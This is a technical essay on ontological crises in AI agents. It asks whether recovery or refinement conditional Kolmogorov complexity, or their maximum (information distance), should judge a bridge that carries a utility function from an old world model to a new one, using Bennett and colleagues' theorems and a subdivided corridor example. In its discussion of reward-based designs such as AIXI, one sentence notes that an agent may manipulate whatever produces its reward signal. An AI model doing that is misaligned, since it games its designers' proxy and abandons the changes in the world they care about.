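# Which direction of conditional Kolmogorov complexity measures a good bridge between an old and a new world model

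## Carrying a utility function from an old world model to a new one

An ontological crisis occurs when an agent's goal refers to the states of one world model and the agent then adopts a model with different states. Its utility function assigns values only to the old states, so it needs a translation between the two models to keep pursuing its goal. Many translations are possible, but most are worthless.

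Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data, is one way to measure how far apart two descriptions are. Its conditional form can measure either the number of bits needed to get the old description from the new one or the number needed to get the new one from the old. The two numbers can be very different, and it isn't obvious which matters to an agent that wants to keep its old goal.

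### World models and the goals defined on them

A world model, or ontology, is the set of states an agent thinks the world can be in, with rules for how states change and what the agent observes in each. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, writes it as a pair (p, T) over a finite set Z of hidden states, where p specifies which states produce which observations and T gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the agent's action. The agent never sees the state directly, so it keeps a belief, a probability distribution over Z, and revises it as observations come in. The model can be wrong. In Levine's example, a pizza drone's map labels a highway as the delivery address, so the drone will set the pizza down in traffic even if its goal is friendly.

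A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes, and the agent chooses actions to maximize the expected number. Levine assigns utility to whole histories of the world, but assigning it to single states is simpler and is enough here. The classical argument for using a utility function is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which concerns preferences over lotteries, meaning gambles on a finite set of outcomes. If those preferences are complete, free of cycles, continuous in the probabilities and unaffected by mixing the same third lottery into both options, then some utility function represents them, and it is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. But the theorem assumes a fixed set of outcomes, so it doesn't determine how to assign utilities to a new set.

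Ordinary learning never forces such a swap. When an agent learns that it is in the third room and not the second, its belief shifts between states in Z, and every state keeps its utility. Levine keeps (p, T) fixed throughout, but notes that real agents also revise the model itself. Revising the model causes the crisis.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that models the world using classical physics and has the goal of keeping some region of space at a particular temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the programmer can write the goal as a function of how atoms move. If the agent then replaces its classical model with a quantum one, atoms are no longer fundamental or even clearly defined, and the new model may not refer to them at all. The region's temperature hasn't changed, but the utility function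 has lost its inputs.

There are two obvious alternatives to translating the old utility function, and neither is much good. The programmer could write a new utility function for the new model, but may not be able to read a model that the agent has learned from experience. Or the programmer could define utility over the agent's percepts, its raw inputs, since the possible inputs stay the same when the model changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, does this by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about changes in the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and an agent may manipulate whatever produces the signal.

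### The bridge runs from new to old

The utility function U assigns a real number to each state of the old model, O0. De Blanc proposes building a function φ, called a bridge here, that maps each state of the new model, O1, to a state of O0. The composition U∘φ is then a utility function on O1 that assigns each state n the value U(φ(n)).

The bridge may also be stochastic, returning a probability distribution over old states instead of a single one. If φ(o|n) is the probability that new state n counts as old state o, the transferred utility of n is the average Σ φ(o|n)·U(o) over all old states o. For example, if n has a 50% chance of counting as an old state worth 0 and a 50% chance of counting as one worth 1, its utility is 0.5. For the temperature agent, a bridge would map each quantum state to an arrangement of moving atoms, or to a distribution over such arrangements, and the agent could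 then apply the old rule to get a temperature.

Although the agent moves from the old model to the new one, φ maps new states to old ones because U accepts only old states. With a map ψ from old states to new ones, the composition U∘ψ would be undefined. The agent could instead give each new state ψ(o) the utility of the old state o, but any new state that ψ never reaches would have no value, and a new state reached from two old states may get two conflicting values. If ψ were stochastic and the agent had a prior over the old states, it could invert ψ by Bayes's rule, but the inverse would map new states to old ones and so would itself be a bridge.

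### A corridor with 1,024 positions in each square

The rest of the argument uses a variant of an example from de Blanc, in which an agent lives in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, it stays put if it walks into an end wall, and its goal is to stand in the rightmost square. In de Blanc's version, the corridor turns out to have a fifth square. In this variant, the corridor does have four squares, but each contains 1,024 positions the agent had never told apart. A move still carries the agent one square over and doesn't change its position within the square, so the old model's predictions about squares remain correct.

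The new model has 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 states, one for each position. If the positions are numbered in binary from left to right, starting at 0, each is a string of 12 bits. The first two bits identify the square, and the last ten give the place inside it. The natural bridge φ keeps the first two bits and drops the rest. A many-to-one bridge is called a coarse-graining, and the set of new states it maps to one old state is called a cell. This bridge has four cells of 1,024 positions each. If U is 1 on the rightmost square and 0 elsewhere, U∘φ is 1 on positions 3,072 to 4,095 and 0 on the other 3,072. U∘φ is constant within each cell, so the agent is indifferent between any two positions in the rightmost square. A map in the wrong direction, from each square to one representative position, would have given a utility to 4 positions and left 4,092 without one.

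The types determine the direction of the bridge but very little else about it. Any rule that assigns a square to each of the 4,096 positions yields a well-defined U∘φ, and there are 4^4,096, or 2^8,192, such rules. Nearly all of them scatter the valuable positions along the corridor with no pattern, so we need a further criterion to pick out the good ones. De Blanc's criterion measures how well each model can simulate the other through a pair of maps between them, and description length suggests a different one.

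### Measuring descriptions in bits

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and halts. Here, as in *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008), programs are self-delimiting, meaning that no valid program is the beginning of another. A string of 10,000 ones has low complexity because a loop can print it using little beyond the number 10,000, which takes about 14 bits. A record of 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly has no such shortcut. There are fewer than 2^m programs shorter than m bits, and each prints at most one string, so less than a fraction 2^(−k) of n-bit strings have complexity below n − k. For example, fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than 10 bits.

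The value of K(x) depends on the programming language, but only up to an additive constant. Given a compiler from one language to another, any program in the first becomes a program in the second once the compiler is included. If the compiler is 50,000 bits long, the shortest program for any string is at most 50,000 bits longer in the second language than in the first. That difference is negligible for a string of a billion bits, but it is far larger than a string of a hundred bits. Grünwald and Vitányi conclude that a claim like "K(x) = 7" means very little by itself, and that the theory is properly about strings of growing length. They also prove that no program computes K for every string. A program can only approximate K from above, by finding shorter and shorter programs, and in general it cannot determine whether it has found the shortest.

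The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. Let y be 1,000 coin tosses and x the first 500 of them. Then K(x|y) is a small constant, since the program only has to cut its input in half. To print y from x, the program must supply the other 500 tosses, about which x contains no information, so K(y|x) is about 500 bits for all but a few y. Bédard (2025) points out in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* that the counting argument works unchanged when programs also have auxiliary information.

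The chain rule states that K(x,y), the complexity of the pair, equals K(x) + K(y|x) up to a logarithmic term. One way to print both strings is to run the shortest program for x and then the shortest program that turns x into y, so K(x,y) is at most the combined length of these two programs plus a constant. The harder part of the theorem is showing that no program for the pair is substantially shorter. In the coin-toss example, the first half takes 500 bits and the rest takes another 500, for a total of 1,000. In the other order, the full sequence takes 1,000 bits and the first half then takes almost none, so the total is essentially the same.

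The logarithmic term comes from replacing x*, the shortest program for x, with x itself. The rule K(x,y) = K(x) + K(y|x*) holds up to a constant, but x* carries slightly more information than x. Running x* gives x, and measuring its length gives K(x), which cannot in general be computed from x alone. Bédard shows that x* and the pair (x, K(x)) can each be computed from the other by a program of constant length. So replacing x* with x loses at most the information in K(x), which takes roughly log K(x) bits to write. That is about 10 bits for a string of complexity 1,000 and 20 bits for one of complexity a million.

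The mutual information I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y) measures how much information two strings share. For the coin tosses it is 500 + 1,000 − 1,000 = 500 bits, which is the shared first half. It is the same whichever string comes first, again up to a constant. The leftovers can differ, and here K(x|y) is about 0 bits while K(y|x) is about 500.

When x and y are an old and a new description, we call K(old|new) the recovery complexity and K(new|old) the refinement complexity. In the subdivided corridor, the recovery complexity is a small constant, because a program only has to keep the first two bits of the position. The refinement complexity of a typical position is about 10 bits. It is never more than 10 bits plus a constant, because a program can always contain the ten missing bits and append them to the name of the square. And given the square, at most 127 of its 1,024 positions can have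 a program shorter than 7 bits, because only 127 programs are that short.

Ten bits is small compared with the additive constants, so suppose instead that the agent records its position in 1,000 unrelated corridors, each position drawn at random. The old record is about 2,000 bits long and the new one about 12,000. A short program, which is the same for any number of corridors, recovers the old record from the new. Recovering the new record from the old takes about 10,000 bits for nearly every record. The mutual information is about 2,000 bits, which is all the information in the old record. The figure of 10 bits per position used below refers to this larger example.

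### States, whole models and maps

So far the strings have described states, such as a particular square or position. Two other things in the story also have Kolmogorov complexities, which are quite different from those of the states.

The first is the model as a whole. In de Blanc's format, a model with n states consists of an n × n table of transition probabilities for each action and a table of observation probabilities, which can all be written as one string. For the new corridor, each transition table has 4,096² entries, close to 17 million. Yet the string is highly regular, and a short program can produce it from the old model by splitting every square into 1,024 positions and leaving the moves unchanged. The old model is so small that a short program can print it without any input. So K(O1|O0) and K(O0|O1) are both tiny, and the gap of 10 bits per position does not appear. Comparing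 the two models as strings would therefore suggest that they are close in both directions, while comparing typical states would show that they are close in only one.

The other is the bridge itself. Grünwald and Vitányi extend K to functions by taking the length of the shortest program that computes the function's value on every input, to any requested precision. By this measure the natural bridge for the corridor is very simple, because it just keeps the first two bits. But there are 2^8,192 maps from positions to squares, so by the counting argument most of them need a program of about 8,192 bits, or roughly two bits per position.

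The complexity of a bridge φ limits how many bits it takes to recover any single old state. A program for φ, run on the new state n, prints φ(n), so K(φ(n)|n) is at most K(φ) plus a constant. It also follows directly from the definitions that K(φ) can be enormous even when K(φ(n)|n) is small for every n. Under one of the patternless bridges, for example, no individual square takes more than about 2 bits to name, because there are only four squares and a program can print the answer outright.

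An agent choosing a bridge therefore has to decide what it is comparing before it can ask which direction counts. If it compares typical states of the corridor, the recovery cost is close to 0 and the refinement cost is about 10. The larger of the two equals, up to a logarithmic term, the information distance, a symmetric measure defined as the length of the shortest program that converts each description into the other. An agent that only wants to evaluate its old goal in the new model has an obvious reason to look at the recovery cost, while one that worries about how much the bridge throws away has a reason to look at the refinement cost. Should an agent judge a bridge by its recovery cost, its refinement cost, or the larger of the two?

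## Information distance: definition, proof and universality

Two results from *Information Distance* (Bennett, Gács and colleagues, 2010; first published in 1998) support using the larger of the two conditional complexities. The first is that, up to a small error, the larger one is the length of a single program that translates in both directions. The second is that no other measure in a broad class of distances can be much smaller. Neither result involves utility functions, so an agent choosing a bridge needs to know which of their assumptions introduce the second direction, and whether it has any reason to accept them.

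### One program for both directions

Let U(p,x) be the output of a universal computer that runs program p on input x. The information distance E0(x,y) is the length of the shortest program p for which U(p,x) = y and U(p,y) = x. The same program must work in both directions, without a label identifying its input as x or y.

The max distance is E1(x,y) = max{K(x|y), K(y|x)}. E0 is the length of the shortest program that works in both directions. Such a program also works in each direction separately, so E0 is at least E1. E0 also can't be much larger than K(x|y) + K(y|x), because we could join the two one-way programs and add a few bits to separate them and recognise the input. This upper bound is at most about twice the lower one, and where E0 falls between them depends on how much information the two directions can share.

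In some cases the two directions can share all of their information. Suppose that x and y are independent random strings of n bits, so each direction needs about n bits. Bennett and colleagues use the bitwise exclusive-or, x⊕y, which has a 1 wherever the two strings differ and a 0 wherever they agree. If x is 1100 and y is 1010, then x⊕y is 0110. Flipping the second and third bits of x gives y, and flipping the same two bits of y gives x. So the same n bits, plus a constant, are enough for both directions.

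The trick also works when the strings overlap. Take three independent random strings u, v and w of the same length, and let x be u followed by v, and y be v followed by w. The program stores u⊕w. Given x, it combines u with u⊕w to get w, and prints vw. Given y, it combines w with u⊕w to get u, and prints uv. To tell x from y, the program can also store one position where they differ and the bit x has there, which takes only a logarithmic number of bits.

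If one direction needs more information than the other, the longer program can contain the shorter one. For example, if the strings are u and vw, where each letter again stands for n random bits, getting u from vw takes n bits, which can be u⊕v, and getting vw from u takes 2n bits, which can be u⊕v followed by w.

### The Conversion Theorem

Bennett and colleagues prove that such an overlap exists for every pair of strings. Let k1 = K(x|y) and k2 = K(y|x), and suppose that k1 ≤ k2. Their Conversion Theorem states that there is a string d of exactly k2 − k1 bits and a program q of about k1 bits that turns xd (x followed by d) into y and y into xd. More precisely, q has k1 + K(k1,k2) + O(1) bits. The middle term is the number of bits needed to specify k1 and k2, and it grows only with the logarithm of k2.

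The proof starts from the fact that a computer, given k1 and k2, can list all pairs of strings (a,b) for which K(a|b) is at most k1 and K(b|a) is at most k2. It runs all sufficiently short programs on all inputs in parallel, and adds a pair to the list once it has found a short enough program in each direction. The list never ends, but the pair (x,y) appears on it after a finite time.

The proof next turns the list into a graph whose nodes are strings. Joining a directly to b for each listed pair would give some nodes too many edges, because a string a can have up to 2^k2 partners b, while each b has at most 2^k1 partners a. The proof therefore splits a into 2^(k2−k1) copies, each with a different suffix d of k2 − k1 bits. It joins the first 2^k1 partners of a to the copy with the suffix 00…0, the next 2^k1 to the copy with the next suffix, and so on. There are enough copies for all 2^k2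 partners, since each copy takes 2^k1 of them. A string may be both a copy and a partner, with at most 2^k1 edges in each role, so no node has more than 2 × 2^k1 edges.

As each new edge appears, between ad and b, it gets the first colour not already on an edge at ad, b, a or bd. The reason for excluding the colours at a and bd is explained below. Each of these four nodes has at most 2^(k1+1) edges, so 2^(k1+3) colours are enough, and k1 + 3 bits are enough to specify one.

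The program q contains k1, k2 and the colour c of the edge between xd and y. Given xd, it redraws the graph from the beginning until an edge of colour c appears at xd, and then prints the string at the other end, which is y. Given y, it does the same and prints xd. It can't follow the wrong edge, because no node has two edges of the same colour.

We get from x to y by appending d to x and running q, which takes about k2 bits in total. We get from y to x by running q on y and erasing d from the end of the result, which takes only about k1 bits, the length of q. In the example of the 1,000 corridors, x is the old record of squares and y is the new record of positions. Here d can be the 10,000 bits that give the places inside the squares, and q can be a short program that merges these bits with the list of squares or separates them again.

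The definition of E0 requires one program that works in both directions without the direction as an input, and the combined string qd can do this. Given an input z, the program redraws the graph and looks for the first edge of colour c that touches either z or zd. If z is x, this is the edge at xd, and it leads to y. If z is y, the edge leads to xd, and the program deletes d. The extra excluded colours ensure that no earlier edge at x or yd has colour c, so the search finds the right edge. Since the length of qd exceeds k2 by only a logarithmic term, E0 and E1 are equal up to a logarithmic term.

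The theorem puts no limit on running time, and redrawing the graph could take longer than any real computer could run. The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with one-way functions, which are easy to compute but seem to be hard to invert. A very short program may be enough to invert such a function, but it may need an enormous number of steps.

It also matters whether the computer can erase d. Bennett and colleagues consider reversible computers, whose every step can be undone. Such a computer can't simply delete d. It has to cancel d against another copy of the same information, so it needs the whole program qd in both directions. They prove that the shortest reversible program from x to y has length E0(x,y), up to a constant, so the length is the same in both directions up to a constant. A coarse-graining is meant to discard information, and an ordinary computer can do that with almost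 no program bits.

### The triangle inequality

A metric is a distance that is zero only between identical objects, is the same in both directions and satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour through a third object is never shorter than the direct route. E1 is symmetric by definition. For the triangle inequality, let p be a shortest program that turns x into y, and r a shortest program that turns y into z. Because the programs are self-delimiting, the computer can detect where p ends and r begins, so it can turn x into z by running pr. Therefore K(z|x) ≤ K(y|x) + K(z|y) + c, where the constant c doesn't depend on the strings.

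The same argument holds in the reverse direction. K(y|x) and K(x|y) are each at most E1(x,y), and K(z|y) and K(y|z) are each at most E1(y,z), so E1(x,z) ≤ E1(x,y) + E1(y,z) + c. To remove the constant, Bennett and colleagues add c to the distance between any two different strings and set the distance from a string to itself to 0. This adds c once to the left side of the inequality and twice to the right, so the inequality holds exactly.

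The proof handles each direction separately and takes the maximum only at the end. Hutter (2025) notes in *Properties of Algorithmic Information Distance* that K(x|y) by itself satisfies every metric axiom except symmetry, up to additive constants, and that taking either the maximum or the average of the two directions restores symmetry. So the triangle inequality gives an agent no reason to prefer the maximum. If the agent replaces its model twice, the number of bits needed to recover the original description from the latest one is at most the sum of the bits needed to reverse each replacement, plus a constant.

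Self-delimiting programs are essential here because the triangle inequality fails at constant precision for plain complexity, written C, which allows programs that don't mark their own end. *Precise Expression for the Algorithmic Information Distance* (Bauwens, 2020) gives a short argument for this. Up to constants, the plain distance from the empty string to x is C(x), and the distance from x to the pair (x,y) is at most C(y). If the inequality held, C(x,y) would be at most C(x) + C(y) plus a constant. This is false for some pairs, because a program for the pair also has to mark where the description of x stops.

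In other respects the metric isn't much like distance in ordinary space. Hutter proves that strings can reproduce any finite set of points in Euclidean space at every large scale, with small errors, but that the set of all strings doesn't fit into any Euclidean space, even one with infinitely many dimensions. *Complete bipartite embeddings, lattice non-embeddability, and non-Euclidean powers of information distance* (Hou, 2026) proves that raising the distance to any positive power doesn't change this, and that strings can't reproduce even the integers on a line.

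### Why no admissible distance is much smaller

Another way to measure the distance between two strings of equal length is the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which they differ. Bennett and colleagues point out that a black-and-white photograph and its negative are as far apart as possible by this measure, although they look alike. They wanted a distance that would detect every similarity a computer could find, so they defined a broad class of admissible distances and looked for the smallest one.

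An admissible distance D(x,y) is a metric with two more properties. The first is upper semicomputability, which means that some program can produce a decreasing sequence of upper bounds that converges to D(x,y). This is weaker than computability and suits a measure of similarity, because more computing time may reveal similarities missed earlier. K(x|y) has this property because a computer can keep searching for shorter programs.

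The other property is a density condition. For every x, the sum of 2^(−D(x,y)) over all other strings y must be at most 1. Each of these strings within distance d of x adds at least 2^(−d) to the sum, so there are at most 2^d of them. The condition excludes useless distances, such as one that puts every pair of different strings at distance 1.

These two properties let us turn a distance into a program. Let f(x,y) be any upper semicomputable function that meets the density condition for each x. Given x, a computer can list the strings y for which f(x,y) is at most n, adding each as soon as it finds a low enough upper bound. The list has at most 2^n entries, so a program can store the position of y in n bits, generate the list up to that position and print y. To be self-delimiting, the program must also show where the n bits end. The density condition guarantees enough self-delimiting codewords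 of about the right lengths, which a limit on the number of strings alone would not. So K(y|x) ≤ f(x,y) + O(1).

K(y|x) is upper semicomputable and meets this density condition, so it is the smallest such function, up to a constant. We haven't used symmetry or the triangle inequality, so one direction of conditional complexity is universal if the density condition applies to only one of the two arguments. If x is the new description and y is the old one, K(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that recovers the old description from the new one, and the condition limits how many old descriptions can be close to a given new one.

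The maximum comes from the symmetry requirement. Let D be an admissible distance. The argument above gives K(y|x) ≤ D(x,y) + O(1). Exchanging the two strings gives K(x|y) ≤ D(y,x) + O(1), which equals D(x,y) + O(1) by symmetry. The larger of the two conditional complexities, E1(x,y), is therefore at most D(x,y) + O(1). E1 is also admissible once we add the constant from the triangle inequality. It meets the density condition because it is never smaller than K(y|x).

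This lower bound doesn't depend on the triangle inequality. Bauwens confirms that we can drop the inequality from the definition, which allows more functions but doesn't change the smallest one.

Vitányi, Balbach and colleagues (2008) apply the result to Hamming distance in *Normalized Information Distance*, a survey of the theory and its uses in data mining. The raw count of differences doesn't meet the density condition, so they replace it with the number of bits needed to list the positions that differ. For two strings of n bits with m differences, this is 2 log n + 4 log log n + 2 + m log n. Two images of 1,024 pixels that differ in 10 pixels are about 135 bits apart by this formula, and E1 can't exceed that by more than a constant. For an image and its negative, the formula gives about 10,275 bits, but E1 is a small constant because a short program can invert every pixel.

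The survey also defines admissible distances differently. It allows a "possibly asymmetric" function and omits the triangle inequality from the formal definition, but adds a second density condition. For each x, the sum of 2^(−D(x,y)) over all y must be at most 1, and for each y, the sum over all x must also be at most 1. In the 1998 definition, the second condition follows from the first by symmetry.

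The listing argument works for each density condition separately, so the first gives K(y|x) ≤ D(x,y) + O(1) and the second gives K(x|y) ≤ D(x,y) + O(1). The maximum of K(y|x) and K(x|y) is therefore still a lower bound on D, up to an additive constant, even if D is not symmetric. K(y|x) alone fails the second condition. If y is the empty string, a program of constant length produces it from any x, so infinitely many strings x lie within a fixed distance of y and the sum diverges.

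*The similarity metric* gives a third version, which requires D to be symmetric and to equal the length of a program that computes each string from the other. D immediately can't be smaller than E0, because two-way conversion is part of the definition.

The second density condition is very restrictive for a coarse-graining. In the example of the 1,000 corridors, each old record is compatible with 2^10,000 new ones, all of them easy to convert back. But the condition allows at most 2^9,980 of these to lie within 9,980 bits of the old record, which is fewer than one in a million. Any distance that meets the condition must therefore place almost every new record about 10,000 bits or more from the old record it refines, however easy it is to recover the old record from the new one. This follows from counting alone and doesn't depend on what the agent values.

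Imposing the condition, or symmetry, rules out K(y|x) as a distance. Bennett and colleagues reject K(y|x) because it would make the empty string close to every string, while intuitively a long random string isn't close to the empty string. Vitányi and colleagues give the example of a blank canvas and the *Mona Lisa*. Instructions for turning the canvas into the painting must contain a full description of the painting, but the reverse instructions are short.

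This is a good objection if the aim is to group similar pictures, as the survey's practical methods do with a version of E1 divided by the larger of K(x) and K(y). It is much weaker against judging a bridge by the length of the shortest recovery program, because a bridge is supposed to discard distinctions that the old utility function never made. An agent can want a short program that computes the canvas from the painting without believing that the two are alike. The universality theorem shows which symmetric distance to use once we have decided we want one, but it gives no reason to make that decision.

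### Adding the two costs

Adding the two conditional complexities also gives a symmetric measure, the sum distance K(x|y) + K(y|x). It ranges from E1, when one of the complexities is zero, to 2E1, when they are equal. For two independent random strings of n bits, the sum is about 2n, although the exclusive-or program converts each string into the other with about n bits. The sum overestimates the length of a two-way program whenever the same information can be used in both directions.

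A reversible computer that turns x into y and doesn't keep its program afterwards has to take in about K(y|x) bits that x lacks. It finishes with about K(x|y) bits of leftover information that someone must erase. Bennett and colleagues define a distance E3 as the smallest possible total of bits supplied and bits erased, and prove that it equals the sum K(x|y) + K(y|x) up to a logarithmic term.

The max and sum distances can also give a string very different numbers of neighbours. Bennett and colleagues find that for a random string x of n bits, about 2^d strings of the same length lie within max distance d, but only about 2^(d/2) lie within sum distance d. Since x is about as complex as an n-bit string can be, another n-bit string y can't be much more complex than x. By the chain rule, K(y|x) then can't be much larger than K(x|y). If these two conditional complexities add up to at most d,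 K(y|x) is at most about d/2, and only about 2^(d/2) strings y satisfy that.

For the corridors, the maximum and the sum both come to about 10,000 bits, because recovering the old description from the new one takes close to 0 bits. They differ substantially only if each description contains a lot of information that the other lacks, which can't happen when a short program computes the old description from the new one.

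A physicist might care instead about the difference between the two conditional complexities. By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat into the environment. Bennett and colleagues therefore take the minimum net heat released by turning x into y, in units of that amount, to be about K(x|y) − K(y|x), the number of bits erased minus the number supplied. This difference changes sign when we reverse the direction. Reducing the new corridor record to the old one releases at least as much heat as erasing about 10,000 bits, and an ideal machine could recover the same amount by going the other way.

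### How exact the equality is

Bennett and colleagues proved that E0 and E1 are equal up to a logarithmic term, and guessed that the error couldn't be reduced to a constant. In 2009, M. M. Hassan Mahmud published a proof that it could. Bauwens (2019), in *Information Distance Revisited*, reported an error in that proof and showed that the claim is false for self-delimiting programs. The 2020 paper sharpens this result by showing that, for every length n, E0 exceeds E1 by at least a constant multiple of log log n for some pair of n-bit strings. The gap remains even if the computer is told which direction to convert in.

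The cause is a kind of fragmentation. We can picture each self-delimiting program as the interval of all infinite bit sequences that begin with it. A 3-bit program takes up 1/8 of the space, and a 10-bit program takes up 1/1,024. For a given input, programs with different outputs need separate intervals. A two-way program for x and y therefore needs an interval that is free both when the input is x and when it is y.

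Bauwens turns this into a game between two players. Alice requests intervals for pairs of strings, with a limit on the total size of her requests for any one string, and Bob has to find an interval for each request. Alice starts with many tiny requests, which scatter Bob's intervals across the space. Eventually plenty of space is still free, but no single gap is big enough for a larger request.

Bob would succeed if he could use several small pieces instead of one interval. Bauwens proves that a random bit sequence, used as the program, converts x to y and y to x with probability 2^(−E1(x,y)), up to a constant factor. So E1 correctly measures the total space that two-way programs occupy. The error arises only because E0 is defined as the length of a single program.

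Fragmentation is a problem for large requests, which correspond to short distances. Bauwens proves that E0 and E1 are equal up to a constant if both strings have n bits and E1 is at least 1.01 log n, which is about 20 bits for strings of a million bits. The 2019 paper required a distance of at least 6 log n. For strings of any lengths, E0 exceeds E1 by at most a constant multiple of log log K(x,y), plus a constant.

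With plain complexity, the equality holds up to a constant for every pair, and the proof is a simpler version of the colouring argument. For each n, two strings share an edge if both of their conditional complexities are below n. Each string then has fewer than 2^n neighbours, so 2^(n+1) colours are enough to colour the edges, and an edge's colour, written in n + 1 bits, serves as the two-way program. The program's length determines n, so the program doesn't need to include it. However, plain complexity doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality at this precision.

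The correction is small for an agent comparing world models. The old and new corridor records have a joint complexity of about 12,000 bits, and log log 12,000 is less than 4. E0 and E1 can therefore differ by only a small multiple of 4 bits, plus a constant, while the distance is about 10,000 bits.

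## What the symmetric distance reports when the new model is richer

In the example of the 1,000 corridors, a short program recovers the old record exactly from the new one, yet the max distance between the two records is about 10,000 bits. Any new model that adds a lot of detail will be far from the old one by this measure, because the max distance can't be much smaller than the difference in complexity between the two descriptions, however much they have in common.

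### Added detail sets a minimum distance

One way to print the new description is to print the old one and then convert it. This takes K(old) + K(new|old) bits plus a constant c, so K(new) is at most that. Therefore K(new|old) is at least K(new) − K(old) − c. E1 is the larger of the two conditional complexities, so

E1(old,new) ≥ K(new) − K(old) − c.

The right-hand side depends only on how complex the two descriptions are, so it is the same whether the new description contains all of the old one or is unrelated to it.

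The chain rule gives a more exact result. K(old) + K(new|old) and K(new) + K(old|new) both equal the complexity of the pair, up to a logarithmic term. Setting them equal and rearranging gives

K(new|old) − K(old|new) = K(new) − K(old),

again up to a logarithmic term. Bennett and colleagues use the same identity to compare two measures of the heat a computation releases, and credit it to Wojciech Zurek, one of the paper's five authors.

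In other words, the refinement cost is the recovery cost plus the complexity that the new description adds. If the new description is more complex than the old one, the refinement cost is the larger of the two, so E1 equals it. For the corridors, the recovery cost is close to 0 and the new description adds 12,000 − 2,000 bits of complexity, so E1 is about 10,000 bits. If the new description is simpler, E1 equals the recovery cost, with no reduction for the lower complexity.

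In the Conversion Theorem, the added complexity is the length of d, the string needed only to go from the simpler description to the more complex one. When a short program computes the bridge, the two-way program q is also short, so d makes up nearly all of the distance. But a bridge goes from new states to old ones, and in that direction the computer erases d. The max distance between a new state and its old counterpart therefore mostly counts the bits that the bridge is supposed to discard.

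Another admissible distance wouldn't help, because the density conditions ensure that under every such distance, almost all the new records in a large cell are far from their old record. The new records in a cell are also far from one another. Bennett and colleagues prove that if a short program can list a set of 2^d strings, almost all pairs in the set are at least about d bits apart. One such set consists of the 2^10,000 new records that put the agent in the leftmost square of every one of the 1,000 corridors. A typical pair in this set is about 10,000 bits apart, even though U∘φ gives every member the same value.

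### Three candidates for the same old description

A large distance would do no harm if it were equally large for every option. To see whether it changes the agent's choice, suppose that the old description x is 1,000 random bits, and that the agent finds three descriptions in its new model that might carry the same information. Candidate A is x followed by 9,000 more random bits. Candidate B is 1,000 random bits unrelated to x. Candidate C is the first 500 bits of x followed by 500 unrelated bits. The costs, in bits and ignoring small terms, are:

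| Candidate | Recovery cost | Refinement cost | Max distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: all of x, plus 9,000 bits | 0 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| B: unrelated to x | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| C: half of x, plus 500 bits | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The recovery cost ranks A first, C second and B last. The max distance ranks C first, B second and A last, so it places B, which has no information about x, above A, which contains x in full. The sum distance gives the same order, with values of 1,000 for C, 2,000 for B and 9,000 for A.

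This would be a bad way to choose where to carry a utility function. Suppose U is 1 when the 700th bit of x is 1, and 0 otherwise. The agent can read that bit from A, but neither B nor C contains it, so with either of those the agent could only guess.

A ranks last because it adds so much to x. If it added only 400 bits, its max distance would be 400 and it would rank first. It falls behind C once it adds more than 500 bits and behind B once it adds more than 1,000, although the agent can read x from it just as easily in every case.

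The identity also implies that the two measures can rank richer candidates differently only when the candidates differ in complexity, apart from near-ties within the logarithmic error. For a candidate y at least as complex as x, the max distance is K(x|y) + K(y) − K(x). The old description is fixed, so K(x) is the same for every candidate and can't affect the ranking. If two candidates are equally complex, K(y) is also the same for both, so the max distance ranks them by K(x|y) alone, as the other measure does. B and C are equally complex, and both measures prefer C. A is 9,000 bits more complex than either, and its position in the ranking depends on the measure.

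By the chain rule, K(x|y) + K(y) is K(x,y), so the max distance ranks richer candidates by the length of the shortest program that prints the old and new descriptions together. This favours new descriptions that don't add much. Occam's razor doesn't justify this, because any preference for simplicity belongs in the agent's earlier decision to adopt the new model, which it presumably made because the model predicts observations better. When the agent then looks for its old goal in the new model, the max distance counts one bit of extra detail as being as bad as one bit of lost information about the old state. I can't see how a utility function defined only on old states would justify weighting the two equally.

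### Genomes of different lengths

Researchers ran into the same problem when they tried to use information distance for classification. Vitányi and colleagues give the example of two related bacteria, *E. coli*, with a genome of about 4.8 million bases, and *H. influenzae*, with about 1.8 million. The max distance between them mostly reflects the difference in length. By this measure, *H. influenzae* would be closer to *A. fulgidus*, a much more distant relative with 2.18 million bases, than to *E. coli*.

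A rough calculation shows that no amount of shared ancestry could fix this. Each base takes two bits to write, since there are four kinds. If the genomes can hardly be compressed, *E. coli* has a complexity of about 9.6 million bits and *H. influenzae* about 3.6 million, so by the complexity bound they are at least 6 million bits apart. *A. fulgidus* has a complexity of about 4.4 million bits, so its distance from *H. influenzae* can't be much more than 4.4 million, even if the two genomes have nothing in common. The conditional complexity of *H. influenzae* given *E. coli* doesn't have this problem, because any information the two genomes share shortens the program needed to produce *H. influenzae* from *E. coli*.

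The standard remedy is the normalised information distance, which divides the max distance by the larger of the two complexities:

e(x,y) = max{K(x|y), K(y|x)} / max{K(x), K(y)}.

The normalised distance runs from 0 for strings that are essentially the same to 1 for strings with nothing in common. *The similarity metric* proves that it satisfies the triangle inequality, up to an error that shrinks as the strings become more complex, and that it has its own version of universality among normalised distances. Using the length of the strings as the denominator would break the triangle inequality, and using K(x,y) would give two unrelated strings of equal complexity a distance of 1/2 when it should be 1.

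If y is the more complex string, the formula becomes 1 − I(x:y)/K(y), where I(x:y) is the mutual information. The normalised distance is the fraction of the larger description that the two strings don't share. This gives a sensible answer for the genomes, since *E. coli* could be as close as 1 − 3.6/9.6, or about 0.63, to *H. influenzae*, while an unrelated genome would be at a distance of 1.

The normalised distances are 0.9 for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C. Normalising moves A ahead of the unrelated string B, but C still comes first even though it contains only half of x. Normalising works for the genomes because the competing candidate there is a distant relative, but it doesn't work when a competing candidate shares some of the old information and adds less of its own.

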